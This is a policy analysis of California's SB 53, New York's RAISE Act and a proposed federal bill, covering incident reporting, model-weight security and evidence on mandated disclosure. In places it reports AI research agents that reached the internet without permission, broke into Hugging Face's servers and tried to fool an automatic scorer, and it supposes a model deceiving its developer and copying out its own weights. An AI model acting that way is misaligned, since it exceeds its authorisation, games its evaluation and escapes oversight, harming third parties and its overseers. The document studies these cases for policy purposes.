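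The law's most demanding provision requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents, and materially false statements about compliance, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company subject to the penalty, so a single fine would matter less than the publicity. The penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents.

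A company that finds a promise too expensive to keep can also lawfully weaken it. The company writes its own framework and may change it, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. By contrast, a company with a purely voluntary policy could drop a promise without telling anyone.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of SB 53 word for word, including the thresholds for computing power and revenue, the ten topics a developer's framework must cover, the duty to comply with that framework, and the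 definition of a critical safety incident. The act does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's deadline is much shorter. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The second condition stops a company from delaying its report by putting off that determination. As in California, the fines apply only to large developers. They are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

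The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement with this office and paying a share of its costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the developer does not have to show that its model is safe. The main benefit is that the office gets funding and a contact at each large developer. Developers also need the office's agreement to submit summaries on internal use on any schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California they can choose a different schedule themselves.

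### What the laws require about model weights

California and New York each cover the security of model weights in one item on the list of topics that a developer's framework must address. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company. New York's item has the same wording, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" these practices.

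Neither law requires a particular level of protection. A developer could write that it keeps its weights on a password-protected server in a locked room, and it would comply with this item as long as the description was true and the developer kept following it. Both laws also require a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but neither names a security standard that it must meet.

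The item is also limited to "unreleased" weights, and neither law defines "unreleased". Sensibly read, the term covers all weights the company has not published, including those of models it sells access to, but a company could argue that it covers only models not yet on sale. The item does not cover algorithmic insights on any reading. A developer could leave the kind of files that Linwei Ding took from Google out of its framework and still satisfy both states.

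The duty still has some value. Customers and legislators can compare companies' descriptions. Once a company has described a specific practice, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights, the attorney general can penalise it for abandoning that practice without changing the framework. But this gives cautious companies a reason to describe their security in general terms, because a vague promise is harder to break. New York's "in detail" requirement may discourage this, depending on how strictly the new office interprets it.

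### If someone copies the weights

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that an engineer has copied the weights of its best model and taken the copy abroad. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it to cause harm yet.

California's SB 53 does not require the developer to report the theft to anyone, because the theft is not a critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, counts as one only when it "results in death or bodily injury". The same condition applies to loss of control of a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, but no such harm has occurred here. The last category requires no injury, but it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and here a person stole the weights.

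Even if the stolen weights are worth more than $1 billion, their theft probably does not count as property damage under the law. The law covers intangible property, but the damage has to arise from something a model did, and the model in this example did nothing. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and the theft is not yet a critical safety incident, however dangerous it may be.

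The result is the same under New York's law because it uses the same definition. If someone were later injured because of the theft, the developer would have 15 days to tell California and 72 hours to tell New York. But the developer cannot see what the thieves do with their copy, so it might never connect the injury with the theft.

A federal bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require a report even if no one was hurt. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced it in the House on 25 June. Developers would have to report to the secretary of commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that someone had stolen weights or gained unauthorised access to them. The developer in the example would have to report by 8 March, or sooner if the theft posed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Each day of a continuing violation could cost it up to $2 million.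 The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, also drops the condition that someone must be hurt.

The table compares the theft with some similar events, assuming that Moran's bill covers the model.

| Event | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| A person copies the weights and no injury follows | No report | Report within 7 days |
| A person copies the weights and an injury results | Report within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York) | Report within 7 days of learning of the theft |
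| A person tries to copy the weights and fails | No report | Report within 7 days if the attempt had a credible chance |
| Outsiders use a restricted model without reaching its weights | No report, unless catastrophic harm results | Probably no report |
| A model deceives its developer and copies its own weights out of the company | Report if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 7 days |

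In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Even Moran's bill might not have required Anthropic to report this, because by all accounts the outsiders did not access the model's weights.

Someone might still report the theft in the example. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This part of the law defines a critical safety incident more widely, to include theft of weights that causes damage to property. The wider definition affects which employees are protected but doesn't require the company to report anything more. If the developer promised in its framework to notify the government of any theft, it would have to do so. Both states' duties also add to those under other laws, which may require a report for different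 reasons.

To encourage candour, Moran's bill would stop litigants from using a developer's report against the developer in court, and would stop federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the report to respond to the danger, and prosecutors could bring a case using evidence obtained independently. The drawback is that if an agency learned from these reports that a company's security was poor, it might be unable to use them as grounds for ordering the company to improve.

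### The Hugging Face attack under the same definitions

The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. New York's law was not yet in force, but its wording will matter in future cases. Nobody died, and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if its agents had used deception to get around its controls or monitoring.

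The agents' behaviour may count as deception under the definition, since agents had reached the internet without permission and many were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. The definition excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking, not deception. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told its models to hack but not to break into another company's servers. However, the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a developer can reasonably doubt that an attack on a company that hosts AI models shows a greater risk of 50 deaths. Snow's view that the attack did not meet the definition is therefore defensible, which suggests that the definition is too narrow.

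Moran's bill would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight, circumvent safeguards or gain unauthorised access to systems, however little harm they caused. If the bill had been in force and had applied to OpenAI's research model, a report could have been due by 4 July, a week before the break-in began, because OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the agents on 27 June. The report probably would not have prevented the break-in, since officials would have had only a few days to notice what OpenAI's own staff had missed.

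CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the attack, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. The state can therefore use laws other than a disclosure law to act after an incident, but in this case it depended on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators chose to publish.

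### Redactions for trade secrets and security

Both states let a developer redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the developer decides what is necessary, and neither law requires it to send the unredacted version to the regulator. An unjustified redaction could therefore stand until someone persuaded the attorney general to investigate.

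Incident reports and summaries about internal use are not public, and both states exempt them from public-records requests. In California, legislators and the governor may receive incident reports, but CalMatters (2025) notes that these copies may lack information that companies describe as trade secrets. California's emergency office will produce annual summaries of incidents from 2027, and New York's office from 2028, with the details combined and the companies' names removed. Because these laws cover so few companies, a summary vague enough to hide which one had an incident may not explain much about what happened.

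The case for redacting security details is strong because an exact account of who can access the model weights and what triggers an alarm would help a thief more than anyone else. California's legislature also found that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Trade secrets deserve some protection for a similar reason, because a company that published its training methods would give foreign spies the algorithmic insights they want.

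These are good reasons to withhold information from the public, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it confidential. Under Anthropic's 2026 proposal, developers would publish an outline of their security programmes and give an agency the details on request, so an official could check whether a redaction was justified. The agency would also become a target for attackers, because it would hold detailed descriptions of every laboratory's defences. It could reduce this danger by inspecting the most sensitive documents at the company and keeping no copies.

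### Models that stay inside the company

Developers must publish reports on test results only if they deploy a model, which both states define as making it available to a third party. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company could use its most capable model internally for a year, to write code or design the next model, without publishing such a report. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would not have needed a transparency report, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

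Both laws address internal use. A developer must explain in its framework how it manages the risks, including the risk that a model gets round oversight, and how it reviews those risks before using a model "extensively internally". The regulator also gets the periodic summaries, but these cover only whatever assessments the developer has made, and they may arrive months after staff began to rely on a model. The public sees only the general plan, and a developer below the revenue threshold does not have to send the summaries.

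Tying public reports to release is practical because customers first face the risk then, and release has a clear date. A model in development may change every day, so a report on each version would take a lot of work and soon be out of date. Publishing the abilities of unreleased models could also reveal a company's research plans to its rivals. But these are not arguments against a short confidential notice when a company first uses a model extensively for its own work. SB 53 already requires developers to explain how they review that decision, so they should be able to say when they have made it.

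OpenAI now wants the law to cover earlier stages. In August 2026, after the attack, it asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The monitoring requirement matters for disclosure because developers may not detect incidents they would have to report if they aren't looking for them.

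### Who checks what the companies write

SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group says enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law does not provide for regular inspections to look for incidents that a company has missed or concealed. The law also does not require outside audits. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but it could truthfully write that it uses them very little.

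Security claims are particularly hard to check from outside. Anyone can test some claims about a released model by using it, but only someone with access to the company's systems can find out whether the company restricts access to the model's weights. A false claim might go unnoticed until a theft exposed it. In 2026 Newsom signed two laws that set standards for AI auditors, but CalMatters reports that companies do not have to hire them. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits from 2028.

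One defence of California's choice not to require audits is that in 2025 few auditors knew how to examine a frontier developer, and their standards were immature. A compulsory audit by someone who did not know what to look for could have given false assurance. The state could instead penalise false statements and protect the employees most likely to notice them. This approach was a reasonable place to start, but it depends heavily on employees willing to risk their careers. The defence is also weaker for security, as is Anthropic's argument against fixed standards, because an auditor can check ordinary things such as lists of people with access.

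### The case for narrow laws

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), is the fullest defence of SB 53's design. They warn that early rules may entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get the means to check. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, has since joined Anthropic, which had argued for much the same approach in 2025.

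The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, objected that SB 53 would make developers spend time and money preparing for hypothetical risks rather than addressing demonstrable harms. That objection is weaker now that models have broken into other companies' systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying at the time that the bill "does a little, not enough".

The evidence-first argument is a good reason for a law to require few changes in how companies work, but not for it to define narrowly what they must report. A state that wants to learn about the risks before regulating them needs reports of thefts and escapes that hurt no one, just as aviation authorities need reports of near misses. Singer and colleagues accept that California must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

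A high threshold is useful because a small office could miss serious cases among hundreds of trivial ones if companies had to report every unauthorised login or odd response. But copying the full weights of a frontier model is uncommon and serious, and a report of it would be most useful before anyone was hurt, while investigators could still trace the thief and likely victims could prepare. Moran's bill would exclude some trivial reports by covering failed thefts only if they had a credible chance of success.

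California may widen its definition soon. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that on 18 November 2026 a panel convened by Newsom recommended broader incident reporting and a deadline of 48 hours instead of 15 days. The panel also wants the state to go beyond disclosure, with mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies and independent checks throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These are only proposals until the legislature acts. In the September order that led to the recommendations, Newsom specifically asked for reporting of "a range of loss-of-control incidents". If the legislature adds only those, a developer will still have no duty to tell California that a spy has copied its weights until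 someone is injured.

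## When disclosure changes what companies do

California and New York require AI developers to describe their safety and security, but mostly leave it to others to act on any weaknesses. Customers might go elsewhere, investors might complain, and legislators might pass stricter laws. Governments have also used disclosure to address restaurant hygiene, factory pollution and the theft of personal data, and economists have studied how well it worked. Their findings bear on three claims in Arnold's argument: that disclosure lowers a risk only if someone acts on it, that no such response would stop a state attacker in time, and that companies left to themselves protect their models less than the nation needs.

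### From publication to change

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, describe disclosure as an "action cycle". A company publishes information in a standard form. Users notice it, understand it, and change what they buy or do. The company notices the change, works out the reason, and reduces the risk to win the users back.

The policy fails if any step fails. Users may find the information confusing or have no better alternative. A company may not realise why it is losing customers, or may improve its published results while the danger stays the same. Hospitals that must disclose some aspects of patient safety, for example, may discourage high-risk patients from coming or let the unreported aspects get worse.

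Some companies change their practices before anyone reacts to what they disclose. Weil and colleagues cite chemical companies that cut toxic pollution before the public and the press had responded to the figures. An AI developer might likewise fix its security controls before it has to describe them. But these companies usually expect a reaction, and the effect will fade if nobody ever reacts.

Supporters of disclosure are cautious about it. Fung, Graham and Weil examined eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people meant to use it. In their 2013 article, they suggest standards where a government wants companies to adopt particular safety practices, and bans where uneven responses would leave an unacceptable hazard, such as mercury in food. They also advise looking for another approach where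 no agreed measure exists. Their advice on standards and measures counts against relying on disclosure to protect model weights, because the practices a government would want are fairly specific, and neither California nor New York has chosen a measure that would let outsiders compare developers' security.

### Why companies might disclose without a law

Economic theory gives a reason to think disclosure laws are unnecessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, competition leads sellers to reveal their quality voluntarily. Each seller that discloses makes it harder for the others to stay silent, a process economists call unravelling.

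Suppose four AI developers sell similar services, and a free and reliable test gives their security scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30. Customers will pay a dollar a month for each point of security they expect. If nobody publishes a score, customers expect the average of 60 and pay every developer $60. The best developer can therefore raise its price to $90 by publishing. Customers now know that the other three average 50 and will pay each of them only $50, so the developer with 70 gains by publishing too. The remaining two average 40, so the developer with 50 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the last developer's score is 30, even if it doesn't publish.

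*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie 2003) points out that the result depends on customers being able to verify the information at no cost. Suppose instead that a convincing audit costs a developer $25 a month per customer. The best developer still gains by publishing, because it would earn $65 ($90 less $25) instead of the $60 it would earn by staying silent. But the developer that scored 70 would now earn $45 by publishing and $50 by staying silent, so the process stops with three scores hidden. If the audit cost $45, even the best developer would stay silent.

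When customers cannot check a score, any developer can claim a 90, so customers ignore the claims and pay every developer $60. Unravelling also fails if customers cannot act on what they learn, perhaps because they depend on one supplier. Customers may also have no reason to act. A chatbot works just as well for its users after a spy has copied the model, so they may not pay extra for a developer that keeps spies out.

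*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews many other exceptions that economists have found. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that companies may withhold information even when disclosing it is free, if products differ in several ways and customers disagree about what matters. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades when posting was optional. It suggests that some of the best restaurants didn't post because they felt no need to prove themselves, while weaker ones posted to stand out.

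Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can also stop if some sellers do not know their own quality, because a seller with bad news can pass for one with no news. This applies particularly well to security, where a developer may not know whether its defences would stop a skilled spy or whether one is already inside. It may also stay silent simply because the details would help a thief. Customers therefore cannot treat silence as an admission of weakness.

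A law can require developers to disclose information they would otherwise withhold, and it can make their statements more believable by requiring audits or punishing lies. But it cannot easily make customers pay to prevent harm to strangers, who would suffer most of the damage from a stolen model.

### What a company will pay to prevent a theft

Customers' indifference would matter less if developers had enough reason of their own to prevent theft. Arnold reports that advocates of light regulation believe developers do. A simple model shows when the advocates are right.

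Let p0 be the chance that someone steals the model in a given year, and p1 the lower chance if the company adopts a security control that costs c a year. If a theft would cost the company L, the control is worth buying when

(p0 − p1) × L > c.

Society would lose a larger amount, S, which includes the company's loss and everyone else's. It gains from the control whenever (p0 − p1) × S is greater than c. A control whose cost lies between the company's expected benefit and society's is therefore worthwhile for society but not for the company.

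In a hypothetical example, a security control costs $300 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. A theft would cost the company $2 billion and society $20 billion. The control is worth 0.06 × $2 billion, or $120 million a year, to the company, which would not buy it because it costs more than that. It is worth $1.2 billion a year to society, four times what it costs.

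Disclosure can narrow this gap by making theft more expensive for the company. Suppose customers and investors hear about a fraction q of thefts and punish the company for those, at a cost of R each. The company's expected loss from a theft then rises from L to L + qR. The table shows what happens if R is $8 billion.

| Situation | Yearly value of the control to the company | Does the company pay $300 million for it? |
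|---|---|---|
| No theft comes to light | $120 million | No |
| One theft in ten comes to light | $168 million | No |
| Half of thefts come to light | $360 million | Yes |
| Every theft comes to light | $600 million | Yes |
| Every theft comes to light, but the control only cuts the chance of theft from 10 to 9.5 percent | $50 million | No |

With these numbers, the company buys the control if more than 37.5 percent of thefts come to light. But it would buy every control that benefits society only if its expected penalty, qR, reached $18 billion, the full loss to everyone else.

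Current law does little to raise q, since California's SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a theft until someone is hurt, and skilled spies try to avoid detection. A penalty for known thefts also gives a company a reason not to look for them. If the chance of theft is 10 percent and better monitoring raises the share of thefts discovered from a tenth to a half, the expected penalty rises by $320 million a year, on top of the cost of the monitoring. A company might still pay for the monitoring if early detection stopped enough thefts. The legal protection for reports in Moran's federal bill would weaken the incentive not to look for thefts, but it would also make the penalty smaller.

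Customers could instead penalise a company for weak security before any theft. If weak security cost the company $250 million a year in lost profit, the control would be worth $370 million to it, even if few thefts became public. But if customers recognised weak security only a quarter of the time, the control's value would drop to about $180 million, and the company would again refuse to buy it.

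In the last row of the table, the company faces an attacker who can defeat most of the security controls it buys. Publicity cannot help much here, because the control would cost $300 million and even society as a whole would gain only $100 million a year from it. The company is right not to buy it, and needs better methods or help from the government.

The model supports Arnold's claim that companies left alone invest too little in security, as long as a theft would seriously harm other people. The size of the shortfall depends on numbers that nobody knows well. A company whose whole value rests on one AI model may have so much to lose that it would buy most of the worthwhile controls without outside pressure.

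### Restaurant hygiene grades

The most influential evidence that disclosure works comes from restaurants in Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection grades in the window. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results in this form.

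Jin and Leslie combined inspection results, tax records and hospital admissions from before and after the cards arrived in January 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue was unrelated to its hygiene score, but afterward restaurants with an A earned about 5 percent more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent relative to the rest of California and to admissions for digestive illnesses unrelated to food.

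The hospital figures mattered most because inspectors might have become more lenient once a bad grade could ruin a business, which would have raised scores while kitchens stayed dirty. Restaurants in cities that had not yet made the cards compulsory improved almost as much as the others, which fits the unravelling theory. But Jin and Leslie warn that these restaurants may have expected the cards to become compulsory soon.

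Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) cast doubt on the hospital finding in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They had hoped to build on it for a trial in Seattle. Using hospital records going back to 1983 and salmonella reports going back to 1964, they found that southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak, mainly from contaminated eggs, that was still subsiding when Los Angeles introduced the cards. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41 percent in 1998, compared with 20 percent in Los Angeles.

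Ho and colleagues then applied the original method to other southern Californian counties, none of which had changed its grading policy in those years, and found an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. The method also depended on food-borne and other digestive illnesses following the same trend in the comparison area, but one was falling and the other rising. Once they corrected this and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, they no longer found an effect from the cards.

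In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) said that the fall in Los Angeles was still pronounced compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved restaurants there too. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Orange County's salmonella rate was already falling in 1996, before the cards were introduced. Ho and colleagues also tested for such spillovers and found no significant evidence of them.

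Nobody in this exchange challenged the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that diners responded to the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* found a similar response in San Francisco, where posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to other restaurants. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received one alert became less likely to receive another.

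No one has proven that the Los Angeles cards made anyone healthier. An AI developer's security rating could similarly improve without the weights becoming any harder to steal. Researchers could check restaurant grades against hospital records, but they have no similar record of thefts for checking a security rating.

### Toxic emissions

Diners can choose another restaurant, but neighbours of a chemical plant have no similar choice, which puts them in a weaker position. After the Bhopal disaster in India, Congress nevertheless chose to inform them. The Toxics Release Inventory, launched in 1988, requires factories across the United States to publish their toxic emissions every year. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains that the aim was to let public pressure change polluters' behaviour, while keeping enforcement cheap and leaving companies free to choose how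 to respond.

Reported releases fell by 43 percent between 1988 and 1999, and policymakers judged the programme a great success. By 2003, 34 states had passed their own disclosure laws that went further on toxic emissions.

It is much less clear that disclosure caused the fall. Nobody had tracked these emissions before, so researchers cannot tell whether they were already declining. Factories also had to obey conventional limits on other pollutants, and the measures they took to comply often reduced toxic emissions too. Comparisons of records from individual petroleum refineries in states with stricter and looser rules suggest that this was an important reason refineries became cleaner. Canada has a similar inventory, and most of the reductions there can also be traced to ordinary regulation.

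People who live near a polluter can protest, but moving away is expensive, and they may have to sell their homes for less once buyers know about the pollution. Published pollution figures do seem to affect house prices, though only within a few miles of the most toxic plants. The people harmed by a stolen AI model would be in an even worse position, since they could be anywhere and would not know in advance that they would be harmed.

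The inventory may well have helped, especially by showing managers and regulators where the worst emissions were. But it operated alongside binding limits, so its record is poor evidence that disclosure can replace them. Congress also did not expect published emissions figures to keep thieves and saboteurs out of chemical plants, and it later addressed that problem through separate security rules.

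### Stolen personal data

Of the three, data-breach notification laws are the most similar to a duty to report stolen model weights. They require a company that loses customers' personal information to tell the people affected. States adopted these laws in different years, so researchers can compare identity theft in states with and without them.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2008) made this comparison in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and found no statistically significant effect. A later version with more years of data (Romanosky et al., 2011) covered 2002 to 2009 and found that a notification law reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1 percent, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

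This result is more impressive than it sounds because, as Romanosky and colleagues note, corporate breaches caused at most about 35 percent of the identity thefts with a known cause. If the whole reduction came from thefts caused by corporate breaches, the laws prevented at least a sixth of them. But the effect appeared only with extra years of data, so it may be fragile. Complaints are also an imperfect measure, because people who have just received a warning may be more likely to notice a theft and report it. That would make the laws look less effective than they are.

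The average also combines laws that differ widely. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that scholars have treated them all as ways to inform consumers. Some also require companies to notify regulators or credit agencies, some let individuals sue, and they differ in how likely harm must be before a company has to report. A state that modeled an AI law on them would have to decide which of these features to include.

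Notification is useful to consumers because, after a theft, they can still cancel a card, change a password or watch their accounts, which makes the stolen data less valuable to the thief. Reporting the theft of model weights could help likely victims and investigators, but it would not disable the stolen copy.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, think these disappointments are typical of mandated disclosure. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure requirements in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois alone, on subjects ranging from mortgages to dog breeders. They reviewed the evidence and concluded that such requirements generally do not help people make better decisions. In a summary of their later book, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot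 be fixed, and can do more harm than good" (Ben-Shahar, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, 2014).

Their main explanation is that lawmakers misjudge readers, most of whom dislike making complicated decisions and don't have time to read the disclosures. Each new disclosure also takes attention away from the others. A requirement succeeds only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it clearly, and readers understand and use it, and these rarely all happen together.

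They also argue that disclosure does harm. Collecting information and drafting documents costs a small company about as much as a large one, so the burden on the small company is greater. A company that has made the required disclosures may feel free to behave worse in other ways. And lawmakers who have passed a disclosure law may consider the problem solved and never pass a more effective rule.

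Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's *More Than You Wanted to Know*, accepts much of the book's psychology but rejects its conclusion. He argues that a disclosure can work without a careful reader if it is designed to influence a quick, intuitive judgement rather than to teach. He thinks a general presumption against disclosure is as mistaken as a general faith in it, and that researchers should test which disclosures work. In The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*, Eric Orts of the Wharton School objects that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore successful cases. He points to accountants' certification of companies' financial reports, which probably reduces fraud, and to investors' ability to sue over lies. Large banks also report to the Federal Reserve, which has more time to study disclosures than a confused consumer does.

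Orts's examples are more relevant to frontier AI than mortgages are. The main readers of a safety framework are journalists, researchers, rival companies and officials, who are paid to understand it. The complaint that disclosure overwhelms consumers is therefore weak here. The complaint about small companies matters less under SB 53, since most of the law's requirements apply only to large developers.

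The fear that disclosure will crowd out better rules is more serious, because it does not depend on any assumption about readers. But so far, American states have not behaved as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would predict. Illinois has added compulsory audits to its disclosure law, and a panel convened by California's governor recommended mandatory standards about a year after SB 53. Congress has passed neither a disclosure law nor a stricter one, so disclosure cannot explain its inaction.

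### Who can act on an AI developer's disclosures

An audience can change a developer's behaviour if it can understand and check what the developer discloses, can help or hurt the developer, and cares about the risk. No audience for AI disclosures fully meets all three conditions, and different audiences fall short in different ways.

Customers have the most direct influence, since they can switch to another developer. They care whether a model is reliable and their own data is safe, but they have little reason to care about the theft of weights and cannot inspect a developer's defences. Large buyers such as banks and government departments are a partial exception because they can demand evidence before signing a contract, and the Defense Department has its own reasons to worry about foreign spies. But customers have no influence over models they do not know about, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden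 AI Frontier* (2025) points out that developers increasingly keep internal models well ahead of anything the public can use.

**Investors** can react within minutes of bad news, and they care about theft because a stolen model could reduce the company's sales. In the notation above, they care about L and R, but they have no financial reason to care about the rest of S unless courts or regulators make the company pay for it. They also rely on the company's account of its security, and security is harder to audit than revenue.

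**Insurers** are better placed to check a company's defences because they can make an inspection a condition of cover. They can also charge less to a company with good defences, so that weak ones cost it money every year rather than only after a disaster. But the premium reflects only the losses the insurer has agreed to pay. If victims cannot successfully sue a developer for what a thief did with its model, their losses will not affect the premium. Many policies also exclude acts of war, which may leave some attacks by states uncovered.

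**Regulators** are supposed to consider the full loss to society, and they can read confidential reports. But they can act only where the law allows it, and SB 53 gives no official the power to order a company to improve its security. Regulators also depend on the companies for expertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that voluntary arrangements to share information with the federal government will probably be insufficient as companies have more to lose from openness.

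Some federal officials can also receive information that should not be published. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that, under the executive order of June 2026, the government may classify the tests it uses to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and that the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision. Such secrecy suits security information, but customers and investors cannot respond to results they never see. Smaller developers also complain that a few large companies are shaping rules that will affect everyone.

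**Legislators**, unlike the others, can require every developer to meet a standard. Disclosure can inform them and give them a reason to act. Amodei originally hoped for this route, and the state laws now under revision suggest that he was partly right. It is also the slowest route. Congress has not yet passed any of the bills that followed the attack on Hugging Face.

### Why a foreign intelligence service is different

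Disclosure can only indirectly affect a foreign intelligence service that steals from an AI developer, by persuading the developer or the government to build better defences. Restaurants respond to disclosure because they need diners, but an intelligence service has no customers to lose when the public learns of an attack, and no reputation for good security to protect. Governments can impose sanctions or expel diplomats, but they must first detect the theft and prove who was responsible.

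Attackers can also read the reports, so a bad security rating would draw spies towards the developer least able to stop them. A bad restaurant grade, by contrast, sends diners away from the dirtiest kitchens, as the county intends.

Disclosure may also help less if only some developers improve their security. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen protects its own diners even if the one across the street stays dirty, but a spy who wants a frontier model may be satisfied with any of several. Suppose three developers have equally good models, and each faces an independent 10 percent chance of theft in a year. The chance that at least one loses its model is about 27 percent. If publicity persuades two of them to cut their risk to 4 percent each, the overall chance falls to about 17 percent. But if spies then concentrate on the third developer and double its risk to 20 percent, the overall chance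 rises again to about 26 percent.

If disclosure led two of three companies with comparable models to improve their security, the country would be hardly any safer, because spies could still steal the third company's model. Public pressure works best on companies with customers or reputations to lose, and others may feel it less. A minimum standard for every developer with a comparable model would address that weakness, provided it was high enough to hinder a state attacker.

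## What developers' safety reports have and have not shown

AI developers have published safety reports for long enough to show what the reports contain, what they miss and who acts on them. A report can mislead readers through omissions or false statements. It can also describe, completely and truthfully, a test that does not measure the danger. A stricter reporting law may reduce omissions and penalties may deter lies, but neither would correct a test that fails to measure the danger.

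### How outsiders grade the companies

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have graded companies' openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on their own models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

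Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 to 40, according to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026). IBM came first, and xAI and the image company Midjourney came last, aicatnews' *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports. But the drop overstates how much more secretive companies became. The 2025 index made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The scores also predate SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, so they provide a baseline for the law but don't show its effects.

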